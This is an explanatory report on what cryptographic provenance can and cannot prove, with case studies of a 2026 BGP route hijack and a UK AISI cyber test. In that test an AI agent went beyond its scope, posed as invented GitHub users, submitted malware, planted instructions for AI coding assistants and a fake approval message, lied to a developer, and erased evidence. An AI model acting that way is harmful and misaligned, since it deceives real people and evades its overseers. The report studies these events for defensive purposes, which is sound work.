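# How far cryptographic provenance can limit covert manipulation of communications by AI systems

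## What a signature proves and where a message can be changed

A digital signature is a value that a computer calculates from a message and a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If the check succeeds, someone who holds the secret key signed the message, and nobody has changed it since. Provenance, a verifiable record of where a message or file came from and what people or programs did to it, relies on signatures. An authenticated channel is a connection that lets the receiver confirm that each message came unchanged from the holder of a given key.

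Generative AI has made these risks more pressing. Microsoft Research warned in *Rethinking trust in direct messages in the AI era* that people can easily repurpose harmless chatbots to impersonate others and sway beliefs. For its *Audio-jacking* demonstration, IBM built a program that intercepted a live conversation between two people and used a language model to change what one of them said when a bank account came up. An AI system with network access could in principle do such things to many people at once. How much cryptography would limit this depends on what a signature proves and where between writer and reader it applies.

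### Signing and checking

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed digital signatures in 1976. Each user has a pair of keys, a secret key sk and a public key pk. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), which sets the rules for US federal agencies, approves three families of algorithm, all of which follow the same outline.

In most signature schemes, the signer's computer first runs the message through a hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length called the digest. According to NIST, it should be computationally infeasible to find an input that produces a given digest, or to find two different inputs that share one. If two messages did share a digest, a signature on one would also be valid for the other.

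The signer then computes

s = Sign(sk, m)

where m is the message and s the signature, and sends m and s together. The reader's computer runs

Verify(pk, m, s)

which returns true or false. It returns true for any signature that the matching secret key made on exactly that message. Move a comma in m and the digest changes, so the answer becomes false. The public key is enough to check a signature and no practical help in making one. Signing also hides nothing: anyone who intercepts a signed note can read it unless the sender has encrypted it as well.

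It took longer to define what it means for signatures to resist forgery. In *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988) complained that people called schemes "secure" without specifying the kind of attack. They ranked the ways to break a scheme by severity. The most severe is a total break, in which the attacker computes the secret key. The least severe is existential forgery, in which the attacker produces a valid signature on at least one new message, which may be nonsense. A scheme that prevents existential forgery also prevents the more severe breaks. They also assumed that the attacker can get the real signer to sign any message, and can choose each request after studying the earlier signatures. A notary, who signs more or less arbitrary documents on demand, is in roughly the same position as that signer.

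Cryptographers now usually state the definition as a game, which the explainer *EUF-CMA and SUF-CMA* sets out. A challenger generates a key pair and gives the attacker the public key. The attacker collects signatures on messages of its choosing, then has to output a fresh message m* with a signature s*. Lecture slides from TU Graz, an Austrian university, express the attacker's chance of winning as a probability. Lightly simplified:

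Adv(A) = Pr[ m* is not in Q, and Verify(pk, m*, s*) = true ]

Here A is the attacker and Q is the list of messages the signer signed at A's request. The scheme is unforgeable if this chance is negligible for every efficient attacker. "Efficient" means the attacker's running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the security parameter, which sets the key length. "Negligible" means the chance eventually falls below one over any such polynomial as the security parameter grows.

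A stricter version also forbids making a second valid signature on a message the signer has already signed. NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard* specifies a scheme designed to have this stricter property and to resist quantum computers. This property has mattered in Bitcoin, where altered but still valid signatures caused trouble. It makes little difference to someone reading a letter, since the words are the same.

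The definition covers every efficient attacker, human or not, and already allows for an AI system that gathers a million signatures. However, security proofs for practical schemes assume that some mathematical problem is hard, such as factoring large numbers or solving certain noisy linear equations, and an AI system could find a better way to solve it. NIST describes the noisy equations as intractable "for the best known techniques", but techniques improve. Attacks that let an outsider sign at will had already broken four of the eleven earlier proposals that Goldwasser and colleagues reviewed, and an AI system has since found an attack on a newer scheme called HAWK.

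In the 1988 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues also wrote that getting the real signer to sign something does not count as forgery, any more than passing around an authentic handwritten signature does. So if an attacker induces someone's own software to sign a false note, the signature is not a forgery in the technical sense, and Verify correctly returns true. For an attacker already inside a person's device or account, this is far easier than breaking the mathematics behind the signature.

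### Tying a key to a name

A public key is a string of digits that doesn't itself identify its owner. NIST points out that anyone with a working key pair could sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States. Unless the reader has some assurance of who owns the key, someone can forge a signature just by "falsely claiming an identity".

Certificates supply that assurance. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named party, issued by a certificate authority, which is an organisation trusted to check the applicant first. The reader's computer runs Verify once with the authority's public key to check the certificate, and again with the key inside the certificate to check the message. Anyone can check a certificate's signature, so certificates can be sent over an untrusted network.

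Checking a certificate also requires the authority's own key. *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper, 2008) explains that a user's software starts out with only a limited number of authority keys. This starting set is called a trust list, and it identifies the issuers whose certificates the program will accept. An authority on the list can vouch for another, which vouches for a third, and so on until the chain reaches a website or person. Every link depends on what the issuer checked. The profile allows an authority to rely on technical proof that the applicant holds the secret key, on the applicant presenting that key, or merely on the applicant's own assertion.

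Certificates can also become untrustworthy before they expire, most obviously when somebody steals the secret key. The authority then revokes the certificate, typically by adding its serial number to a signed list, but the reader's software will accept the thief's signatures until it receives notice of the revocation. Cooper notes that if the authority publishes the list weekly, that notice may take a week to reach everyone reliably. Online status checks are quicker, but the software then has to trust the service that answers them.

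### The path of one note

Suppose a minister emails a colleague, "I will support the amendment on Thursday." The minister's laptop signs the email, several mail servers carry it, and the colleague's phone checks the signature. An AI assistant on the phone then summarizes the morning's mail in a few lines. Something can go wrong at seven places in this process.

1. The minister's laptop is an endpoint, a device on which someone writes or reads messages. Malicious software there could reword the note before signing, or compose one of its own. The signature would cover the false text and the check would pass. NIST cautions that using a product that meets its standard "does not guarantee the security of the overall system".

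2. Someone who gets into the minister's mail account can write as the minister. If the mail service holds the signing key and signs whatever the account sends, the false note leaves with a valid signature. If the key exists only on the laptop, the false note arrives unsigned, and everything depends on the colleague, or the colleague's software, treating a missing signature as a warning.

3. A thief who copies the secret key can sign from anywhere, and no calculation will distinguish the thief's signatures from the minister's. The IT department may hold a copy too, if it generated the key. Swapping the public key does similar damage: if the colleague's phone has stored an impostor's key under the minister's name, the impostor's notes verify and the real ones fail.

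4. Network operators announce to one another which internet addresses they can reach, and a false announcement can divert the note through a stranger's machines. The signature does its job here, because any change to the text makes the check fail. The stranger can still delay the note or throw it away, and can read it if it is unencrypted.

5. A mail server that relays the note has the same powers, and it can also keep a copy and send it again. "I will support the amendment on Thursday" would verify just as well a month later, when a different amendment is up for a vote, unless the signed text includes a date and a subject. Suppression is harder to catch, since a note that never arrives has no signature to check. Serial numbers inside the signed text would expose a gap once a later note got through, and so would a habit of acknowledging receipt.

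6. The colleague's phone runs the check and draws the result on the screen. If an attacker controls the phone, it can show a tick beside anything, or hide the note. An honest phone can mislead as well. Microsoft Research recalls that the padlock symbol in web browsers, which marks an encrypted connection, led people to underestimate the risk from the site at the other end.

7. The assistant reads a genuine note and writes a new sentence about it. If that sentence reports that the minister opposes the amendment, the colleague has read something that the minister never signed, while the original sits intact in the inbox with a valid signature. Apple's AI summaries changed BBC news alerts in much this way.

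Intermediaries can change a message even when there is no attacker. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Public content provenance for organizations* (2025), written jointly with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, observes that they routinely summarise, reformat and republish what others have written, with or without intent to deceive. Readers find the changes hard to detect because the information rarely survives in its original form.

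A signature made on the sender's laptop and checked on the recipient's phone protects the message between the two devices against alteration and forgery, but not against loss. An AI system with access only to the network would have to act on messages there, where the cryptographic protection is strongest. A mail assistant with permission to read, draft and send already has access to messages before they are signed and after they are checked.

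### Four things a reader may want to know

The colleague may want to know whether the note is unchanged, whether a particular key signed it, whether the minister controls that key, and whether the contents are true. Mail programs tend to use one symbol for all four, even though the evidence for each is very different.

A valid signature proves which key signed the note and that the note has not changed since, provided that the signature scheme is secure and the device checking the signature works correctly.

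Whether the minister controls the key is a matter for an identity check, the step outside the cryptography where someone decides which person or organisation gets a key, an account or a connection. The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of certificate authorities and software suppliers, sets the rules for publicly trusted email certificates in its *S/MIME Baseline Requirements* (2026). S/MIME is a long-established format for signed email. The rules define four classes of certificate, each requiring different checks.

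| Class of certificate | Control of the mailbox | Identity of an organisation | Identity of an individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox-validated | Checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Organization-validated | Checked | Checked | Not checked |
| Sponsor-validated | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Individual-validated | Checked | Not checked | Checked |

The authority may check control of a mailbox by emailing a random value to the address and waiting up to 24 hours for a reply that uses it. Someone who had broken into the minister's mailbox could pass this test. Checking an individual's identity requires more evidence, such as a passport or identity card that the authority can compare with the applicant's appearance, though for sponsor-validated certificates an employer may vouch for its own staff. The stated aim of these checks is "reasonable assurance" that the party named in the certificate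 controls the address.

NIST wants proof that a certificate applicant holds the secret key that matches the public key on the application. Without that proof, an applicant could attach their own name to someone else's public key and claim that person's signed messages as their own. The CA/Browser Forum's email rules make "no stipulation" under the heading for this proof. A certificate authority may well ask for it anyway, but the rules prescribe no method.

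Even a perfect identity check would not show who composed the words. Under NIST's definition, a signatory can be a person, an organisation, a device or a process, so software with a key qualifies. If the minister lets an AI assistant use the key, the colleague can tell that the minister's key signed the note, but not whether the minister ever saw it.

Cryptography cannot show whether a message is true. A minister can sign a false statement, and the signature will still verify. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security describes provenance as giving the history of content "without making assertions about the value or truth" of it. Microsoft Research's *Provenance for Trustworthy Digital Media* lists only three questions that provenance should help answer: where something came from, whether anyone has edited it, and who vouches for it.

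Signatures make it harder to disown a lie afterwards, because the colleague can show the signed note to a third party. Microsoft Research has sketched a system that uses this, in which senders attach a cryptographic tag tying a message to their reputation and recipients can report abuse. The system would still need the identity check to link each account dependably to one real person, since otherwise a bad actor could open as many accounts as they liked. It also has a drawback for people with good reason to stay anonymous. Microsoft Research notes that revealing who signed a piece of media can expose its creator to retaliation or coercion.

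### Covert manipulation

Covert manipulation here means altering, impersonating, diverting or suppressing communications without the parties knowing. Impersonation includes posing as a person who does not exist. The definition does not require intent, although the word "manipulation" usually implies it. A careless summary can leave a colleague with the same false belief as a forgery, and the signature on the original does not reveal the problem in either case.

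Open persuasion by a known speaker falls outside the definition. If an AI system identifies itself and argues for the amendment, however skilfully, the minister can still consider the source and discount the argument. The system may argue dishonestly and do harm, but a signature on its messages would still verify, as it should. Whether a message meets the definition depends on what the parties know, so the same text can meet it in one case and not in another. A speech that an AI system drafts and the minister reads, approves and signs is the minister's own. If the system sends the same speech in the minister's name without approval, it has impersonated the minister, even if every word matches what the minister thinks.

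Nine public cases show how these distinctions have worked in practice. People carried out most of the attacks, so the cases are direct evidence about the weak points and only indirect evidence about what an AI system would do with them. The same questions apply to each:

- What did anyone sign, and with whose key?
- Did the checks pass?
- Who ended up deceived, a person or a machine?
- What would have stopped it?
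- How widely do people and organisations use that remedy?

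## The AI agent that invented people to persuade a developer in July 2026

In late July 2026, an AI agent opened accounts on GitHub, a website where programmers share and discuss code, and used them to pose as people who did not exist. It was trying to get a developer to accept a software update containing hidden malicious code. The agent posted from accounts it controlled, without forging signatures or altering messages in transit, so a check on who controlled the accounts would have passed.

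The agent was being tested by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that examines what advanced models can do. The AI system itself did the deceiving, but the unusual test conditions partly explain what happened.

### The test

AISI had set its agents a hacking exercise in which they had to find a protected piece of data inside a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff ran the exercise 122 times, with seven models and two networks, and later found that 10 of the runs included actions beyond the scope of the test. There were 19 such actions in total. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 attempted the exercise 43 times, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of those attempts, or about one in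 five. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was one in 35. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

AISI had deliberately left the internet open, partly so that agents could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests, so the models were running in a configuration the public cannot use. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that in some runs, agents facing the harder network received the instructions for the easier one by mistake. This made the task look impossible to complete within the rules, and AISI suspects that such tasks push models towards rule-breaking. The mistake can't fully explain the behaviour, because in some runs the agent went out of bounds despite having the right instructions.

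Nobody had told the agents to stay off the open internet or not to deceive people. Until then, AISI had not been sure that models with alignment training needed these instructions. Schneier read the prompt AISI published and wrote in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that he thought the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking any.

### What the agent did

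The agent searched GitHub for terms related to its task and found myNetwork, a network scanning program with no connection to the test. The developer's email address used a domain the agent had also seen in the simulated network's records, and the agent took this coincidence as confirmation that the two were connected. It then attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software to reach its users. It submitted a pull request, a proposed change that a project's maintainer can accept or refuse, under the name miraholt31. The request looked like a fix for a crash but concealed a program for installing malware.

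The agent researched the project's maintainers and emailed two developers under false names. It also planted instructions for AI coding assistants in a bug report. Willison (2026) reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical report that also shows a fake automated message, which told the next AI agent reading it that the change had approval and only needed merging.

Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas, was looking for projects to fill out his portfolio after applying unsuccessfully for more than 20 internships. He read the proposed change, recognised the malware and posted a warning on the project's page. The agent denied everything, then used a second account, in the name of a German engineer called Lena Brandt, to vouch for the code. According to AISI's summary of the model's reasoning, the agent planned to wait a few minutes before posting this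 endorsement "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". It then used the first account to thank the second for its independent verification.

In a Reuters interview carried by Carrier Management (2026), Demir said the two replies made him wonder whether he was wrongly accusing someone. He ran the code in an isolated environment, to which the agent briefly gained access, and asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, for a second opinion. The test and Claude both confirmed his suspicion. The agent then replaced the malicious part with a new variant while claiming to have corrected an accident, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. It also rewrote the code's history to remove evidence, according to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*. The maintainer refused the change "for security reasons",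 and GitHub suspended the accounts.

Demir was right about the code but thought a human had written it. "I actually thought it was a human because it was clearly lying to me," he told Reuters. He learned that it was an AI only when AISI contacted him. On 28 July, AISI's security team had noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and shut down the runs within an hour of the alert. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases the margin had been narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

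### Whether the agent knew its targets were real

In its first account, AISI could not say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, and called the picture mixed. At one point the agent reasoned that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", but it still seems to have treated the developers as characters in the exercise.

AISI's researchers later tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). They used the running notes that served as the agent's memory to restart it from the point just before it submitted the malicious change. A simulator without internet access produced the responses to its actions, so nothing reached a real person. They added to the notes up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real human with no part in the test. They then either let the agent continue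 or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the task.

The two methods gave different results. With about four insertions, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. When it continued the task, it kept attacking in every sample, even with all 16 insertions. After the researchers added a section to the notes telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

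Järviniemi and colleagues think this points to "motivated reasoning", in which the goal of finishing the task biases the conclusion. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer of the myNetwork project was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. All the clearly invalid arguments they found favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers rely heavily on the model's written reasoning, though, and concede that they have no clear way to verify it.

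The behaviour recurred in a set of 100 other simulated scenarios, in which Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider 60% of the time. The rate was 32% for GPT-6 Astra, 8% for Claude Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1% or less for the other four models. GPT-6 Astra's rate is hard to interpret because the model stated in 89% of its runs that its tools were returning invented results. The newer Anthropic models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, so their restraint may not carry over to real work.

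These experiments are evidence against the idea that an agent would leave people alone if it could reliably authenticate them, because better evidence about the maintainer changed what Mythos 5 said far more than what it did. In July, a certificate would have correctly shown that the agent had reached GitHub, but it could not have shown whether a particular developer there had agreed to take part in a test. In one simulated challenge, Mythos 5 examined the certificate of a site that appeared to be GitHub and concluded that the site must be real, although the simulator had made up the whole exchange.

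### What the usual checks would have established

GitHub's login ensures that anyone who posts as miraholt31 can log in to that account. The agent could log in both to that account and to Lena Brandt's, so two successful logins are not evidence of two people.

Requiring signed code changes would have added little protection. GitHub checks each signature against a public key on the programmer's own account, so the agent could have made a key pair for each of its accounts and passed. Signing does help against an outsider who passes off code as the work of a developer the project already knows. If myNetwork had accepted changes only from keys on an approved list, it would have kept out miraholt31, but also every honest newcomer.

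The emails raise the same difficulty, because email authentication could at most have confirmed which domain sent them, not whether the people named in them existed.

A signature would have helped against the fake message about approval, because the agent was claiming a decision that only the maintainer could make and did not have the maintainer's key. If the project's software and any AI assistant working on it had accepted approvals only with the maintainer's signature, the message would have had no effect. The assistant is the weak point because it might act on the message without checking the signature.

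A tamper-evident history would have exposed the agent's edits. In such a history every entry includes a digest of the one before:

d(i) = H( d(i−1), m(i) )

Here m(i) is version i of the code, d(i) its digest and H the hash function. If someone alters an early version, every later digest changes, and anyone who kept one of the originals can detect the alteration. Git, which GitHub runs on, already links versions in this way. It also lets contributors replace the history of their own proposals, which programmers often do for innocent reasons such as tidying up. The change can therefore be detected only if somebody else has kept the old digest or text.

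In July, Demir had read the first version before it was rewritten, and Reuters could later check his story against archived GitHub messages and emails from the time. A maintainer who arrived late and saw only the rewritten version would have been in a worse position. Even a complete record would not have disproved the agent's excuse that the malicious part was left over from private testing, because it would show what changed but not why.

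### Proving that an account belongs to a distinct person

AISI could have stopped the agent more simply by restricting its internet access or monitoring the runs live, but it had neither safeguard in place for this exercise. It had judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It is now building both safeguards. Such controls work when the operator is careful, but the developers an agent contacts have no say in them.

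A personhood credential would give the website some protection of its own. An issuer, perhaps a government office, checks that an applicant is a living person who does not already have a credential, and then signs one containing a secret number k. When the holder opens an account somewhere, their device computes

n = F(k, site)

where F is a function that cannot practically be run backwards. The device sends n with a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces the site that n comes from a validly signed credential without revealing k or the holder's name. The same person always produces the same n on GitHub, so GitHub can refuse a second account. On another site the number is different, and the two sites cannot match them.

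The July case is a good argument for limiting each person to one account. Lena Brandt's endorsement was persuasive only because she seemed to be a separate person, and under this rule the agent would have needed a second human's credential to create her. The rule would also have made it difficult for the agent to take on a new identity, which it considered doing after Demir's challenge.

There is also some evidence that such obstacles work on models whose judgement fails. Järviniemi and colleagues found that when Mythos 5 stopped short of an attack in the simulated scenarios, its reasoning mostly cited practical barriers, such as trouble getting an email address or a GitHub account, while Opus 5 mostly cited harm or the limits of the task. The puzzles websites use to screen out bots have become a weaker barrier. GPT-5.6 Sol got through four of them in its run, according to iTnews.

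The most serious objection is that someone could open an account honestly and then hand it to an agent, for money or convenience. The credential shows that a person obtained it, but not who is typing. The agents in AISI's test already shared accounts with each other. One left its GitHub login details in a public place, with instructions, and agents in later runs found and used them. A site can permanently ban anyone who hands over an account, which would deter people who care about their own access but do less to deter someone who needs the money and never meant to use GitHub.

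Privacy is a problem even if the cryptography works perfectly. The issuer has to keep some record of whom it has served, or people could apply twice, and a government might demand that record or a thief might steal it. The limit of one account per person also links everything a person does on a site. A programmer who contributes to both an employer's project and a censorship-evasion tool may have good reasons for using two names.

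Some people also cannot get a usable credential, because they have no documents, their government will not issue one, or the site does not accept their country's issuer. Open-source projects take help from strangers all over the world. Demir was himself a stranger to myNetwork, a Turkish student in Texas who happened to be reading its code. A sign-up rule strict enough to discourage casual visitors might have kept out both him and the agent.

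GitHub's sign-up process did not require this kind of proof in July 2026, since an AI agent opened several accounts. After the incident, AISI advised organisations to maintain ordinary security practices and be careful with outside code.

### Tying an agent to someone responsible

Another approach is to label the agents. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each AI agent its own key pair and a public identifier derived from it. The proposal links the identifier to a fingerprint of the underlying model and to measurements of how the agent behaves, so that a secret change of model would be detectable. The most important part for the July case is delegation, in which a responsible human signs a statement of what the agent may do and until when. A website would verify the agent's signature and then the delegation, and refuse any action the delegation did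 not cover.

This could work well where the operator is honest, as AISI was. If AISI had signed a delegation that only let its agents download tools, a website that checked delegations could have refused to let the agent open an account. If the delegation had been broader, Demir would at least have known that he was arguing with a machine and whom to contact about it.

Agents have also caused trouble outside tests. After a maintainer of the matplotlib library rejected an agent's code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind, according to Anthropic. An identifier linking the agent to its operator would have given him someone to complain to.

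The model's fingerprint would have been less useful in July. All 43 Mythos 5 runs would presumably have had the same fingerprint, and turning the safety filters on or off probably wouldn't have changed it if the filters run as separate programs.

The scheme also depends on an identity check that it does not supply. Ramil and colleagues assume that attackers can register valid identifiers at negligible cost, so an identifier alone proves little, and the reader has to rely on the human named in the delegation. The proposal uses existing logins to identify humans, but the agent opened this kind of account in July. Without a stricter check, an agent could register Lena Brandt as its own responsible human.

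An agent can also leave its identifier off. The one in AISI's test was posing as two people, so it had a reason to do so. An operator could attach the identifier at the edge of its own network, where the agent cannot remove it, but that doesn't address operators who want to stay hidden. A website could instead refuse all software without an identifier, but it would have to distinguish that software from people, which raises again the option of personhood credentials and the objections to them.

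Delegation also creates a privacy risk. Proposals of this type usually keep their public records on a blockchain, which is hard to alter. A programmer who runs a small agent as a hobby could be permanently and publicly linked to it, unless the design hides the link from everyone except investigators, in which case someone would have to decide who qualifies as one.

Ramil and colleagues write that current identity systems cannot verifiably distinguish AI agents from humans, and events in September 2026 support this claim. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers searching for websites where stray agents had gathered, after Reuters documented thousands of them exchanging answers to a timed test on an abandoned German wiki. Observers believed the agents were OpenAI's.

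## The Virtualizor route hijack of August 2026

On 28 August 2026, an attacker began diverting internet traffic meant for Softaculous, a company that makes software for web hosting firms, to the attacker's own server. The agent in AISI's test had lied about who was writing, whereas this attacker changed where messages went. Some computers trying to reach Softaculous downloaded and installed a malicious update to Virtualizor, the company's program for managing virtual servers. The attack passed two cryptographic checks, one on the route and one on the connection. The attacker's identity remains unknown, and no published account suggests that an AI system took part.

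### How networks announce routes

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks, each with its own number. Hetzner, the German hosting company where Softaculous kept the affected servers, is number 24940. Each network uses the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach. The neighbours pass the announcement on, adding their own numbers to a list called the path, until most of the internet has a route to the block. The origin, the network that made the original announcement, is at the right-hand end of the list.

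BGP does not check whether a route's origin holds the addresses it announces. According to xTom's *What Is RPKI, and Why Are More Networks Requiring It* (2026), for decades any network could announce a route to someone else's addresses and most other networks would accept it. A false announcement that draws traffic this way is called a route hijack.

The size of the block matters a great deal. An internet address of the older and still common kind has 32 binary digits, and the number after the slash in a block's name gives how many of them all its addresses share. A block of length L therefore contains

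2^(32 − L)

addresses. The block 162.55.0.0/16 covers every address that starts with 162.55, which makes 65,536. The block 162.55.80.0/24 covers only those that start with 162.55.80, which makes 256.

A router that has routes to both blocks uses the /24 for those 256 addresses, because it always picks the most specific match before it compares anything else. Network operators depend on this rule to send one small block through a different provider without touching the route for the rest. The rule also means that a router stops using the real /16 for those addresses once it receives a false /24, even if the false route looks no better.

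### Thirty-three hours in two waves

At 20:57 UTC on 28 August, a route to 162.55.80.0/24 appeared in routing tables around the world. Until then Hetzner had announced these addresses only as part of its /16, so no other route was as specific. The 256 addresses included Softaculous's update server and the website where its customers log in and pay. According to Virtualizor's own report, *Security Incident* (2026), the announcement came from a hosting network called NexonHost and spread through a larger provider, Zet.net.

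The path ended in the numbers 6204 62390 24940, which stand for Zet.net, NexonHost and Hetzner. Hetzner had not announced the route, but someone had put its number in the origin's place, so NexonHost seemed to be passing on a route from Hetzner. Madory (2026) writes in *Latest BGP Hijack Targets Hosting Software Vendor*, an analysis for the network monitoring company Kentik, that an intruder may have broken into NexonHost, or one of its customers may have exploited gaps in its security. Neither NexonHost nor Zet.net had published a statement by early September, according to Ipregistry's *A 33-Hour BGP Hijack Passed RPKI, Fooled Let's Encrypt, and Shipped Malware*.

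To estimate how far the false route spread, Softaculous used public data from 368 measuring points, most of them in large networks. While the route was spreading, about 72% of these points were sending traffic for the block towards NexonHost. The rest had no /24 route at that moment and used Hetzner's /16 instead. All 368 carried the false route at some time.

These figures count networks, not traffic. The false route appeared and disappeared thousands of times, and other networks automatically suppress routes that do this. For most of the early hours of 29 August, the route appeared at only one measuring point in the ten-minute snapshots in Virtualizor's report, although counts between the eight-hourly full copies can be too low. On average, about 28% of measuring points were diverted over the whole 33 hours, which is a better guide to the risk for a server that checked for an update once,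 at a random moment.

Softaculous noticed the hijack and reported it to Hetzner, which began announcing the /24 itself at about 08:50 on 29 August. Both routes now covered the same /24, so routers chose between them by path length, and Hetzner's path was shorter. The diversion stopped within minutes. Hetzner's /24 reached as many as 363 of the 368 points, far more than the false route ever reached at once, and Madory infers that some networks had been filtering the false route.

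Early that afternoon, Hetzner withdrew its /24. The false route returned at about 19:55 and lasted roughly ten more hours, until Hetzner announced the /24 again. Ipregistry calls the withdrawal the hardest decision to defend in hindsight, and advises operators in this position to keep announcing the smaller block until the offending network's operator has explained the false route. According to Virtualizor's report, Hetzner never alerted Softaculous and acknowledged the hijack only after Softaculous contacted it again on 31 August.

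Softaculous believes the malicious update reached a handful of servers. It can't list them because the update came from the attacker's machine, so its logs don't record it. According to Ipregistry, the hosting provider AlbaHost found alterations on 5 of its 34 machines. Each of these machines runs virtual servers for many customers, so more people were exposed than machines were infected. The attack's purpose is still unclear. Hank (2026), writing to a mailing list for network operators, could see no financial gain that would justify the effort.

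### Why the false route counted as valid

Hetzner had published a route origin authorization (ROA) as a precaution against hijacks. An ROA is a signed record of which network may announce a block of addresses and how small the announced pieces may be. Routers in other networks can compare each announcement with the published ROAs, a check called route origin validation (ROV).

A ROA names a block P, a network A and a maximum length M. Take an announcement of block B, with length L and origin O. It is valid if some ROA satisfies all three of these conditions:

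- B lies inside P
- L ≤ M
- O = A

If at least one ROA covers the block but none meets all three conditions, the announcement is invalid, and networks that apply ROV strictly reject it.

Hetzner's ROA authorized AS24940 to originate routes for 162.55.0.0/16 and for any block within it up to a prefix length of 24. The false announcement was for 162.55.80.0/24, which lies inside that /16, and it gave AS24940 as the origin, so the route was valid. If the ROA's maximum length had been 16, the /24 would have exceeded it and the route would have been invalid.

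By allowing every length from 16 to 24, Hetzner had authorised 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 256 = 511 different blocks, of which it normally announced one. The same three conditions give these results for other announcements:

| Announcement | Maximum length 24 (August 2026) | Maximum length 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Hetzner's usual /16 | Valid | Valid |
| False /24 naming Hetzner as origin | Valid | Invalid |
| False /24 naming NexonHost as origin | Invalid | Invalid |
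| False /16 naming Hetzner as origin | Valid | Valid |
| Hetzner's own emergency /24 | Valid | Invalid |

Even with the loose limit, a hijacker who announced the block under NexonHost's own number would have failed the check. Most accidents look like this, since an operator who mistypes a block seldom also forges an origin. Madory says that ROV is mainly meant to contain such mistakes, and it seems to do this well. *Интернет лихорадит*, a Russian news report (Antipov, 2026), says that CURATOR, a company that tracks routing incidents, credits ROAs with a marked fall in ordinary hijacks and counted just one in the third quarter of 2026. But the sender of a BGP announcement fills in the origin number and can enter a false one. Hetzner's signature proved that Hetzner had published the ROA, but did not show who sent the announcement. Newer checks on the whole route could have caught the invented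 link between Hetzner and NexonHost, though few networks use them.

With a maximum length of 16, the attacker could still have announced a false /16, but the attack would have been much weaker. A false /16 has to compete with the real one on path length and other preferences, so many networks would have kept sending their traffic to Hetzner.

Several specialists think the stricter limit would have changed the outcome. Madory expects that far fewer networks would have carried the false route. Herdes (2026), a network engineer at Cloudflare, wrote that the hijack would "at the very least" have been much less effective. Chariton (2026) was "almost certain" that the attacker would not have obtained a certificate either. These claims cannot be tested directly, and the limit's effect would have depended on how many networks discard invalid routes. According to Ipregistry, most large transit providers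 do, which supports the specialists' view.

The advice to set strict limits predated the hijack. RFC 9319, a technical standard from 2022, recommends that operators generally leave the maximum length out, which has the same effect as setting it to the length of the block. It cites a 2017 measurement in which 12% of authorised blocks had a looser limit, and 84% of those were open to this kind of hijack. APNIC's *RPKI vs social engineering* (2026), from the registry for Asia and the Pacific, also advises operators to match the limit to real operational needs. Two days before the hijack, on the mailing list where Chariton later posted, an engineer at RIPE NCC, the registry for Europe, explained that its dashboard now fills in the exact length by default.

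Hetzner has since tightened its ROA. *The route hijack RPKI called valid*, by Everywan, a company that runs its own network, uses public data to trace the record's history. The maximum prefix length was 24 from at least March 2021 until 1 September 2026, and 16 from 2 September. Hetzner had not publicly explained the change when Everywan wrote.

The strict limit also has a drawback, which Everywan points out and the last row of the table shows. Hetzner stopped the diversion by announcing the /24 itself, and that announcement was valid only because the old limit was loose. Under the new limit, Hetzner would have to publish another ROA before networks that apply ROV would accept an emergency /24. Everywan still recommends the strict limit, provided somebody can change the ROA at any hour. This seems right, because an emergency route is less necessary when a hijack spreads less.

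Zet.net could have prevented this without cryptography. A provider can list the address blocks that each customer may announce and refuse everything else. NexonHost's registered list did not include Hetzner, so a filter built from it would have rejected the false route before it spread. Such filters take work to maintain, and many operators update them by hand or accept everything by default.

### How the attacker got a real certificate

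To deliver the update, the attacker needed a certificate for files.virtualizor.com as well as the diverted traffic. Virtualizor's update program connects over TLS, a protocol that encrypts the connection and requires the server to present a certificate for the name it is using. Without that certificate, the attacker's server would have caused an error. The SANS Internet Storm Center describes TLS as the usual "second line of defense" when someone has tampered with the route.

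Most website certificates depend on an automated identity check, which asks only whether the applicant controls the domain. In a common version, it works like this:

1. The applicant asks a certificate authority for a certificate covering a domain name.
2. The authority replies with a random value, which the applicant has to place at a particular location on the website.
3. The authority looks up the site's internet address, connects to it and requests the value.
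4. If the right value comes back, the authority signs the certificate.

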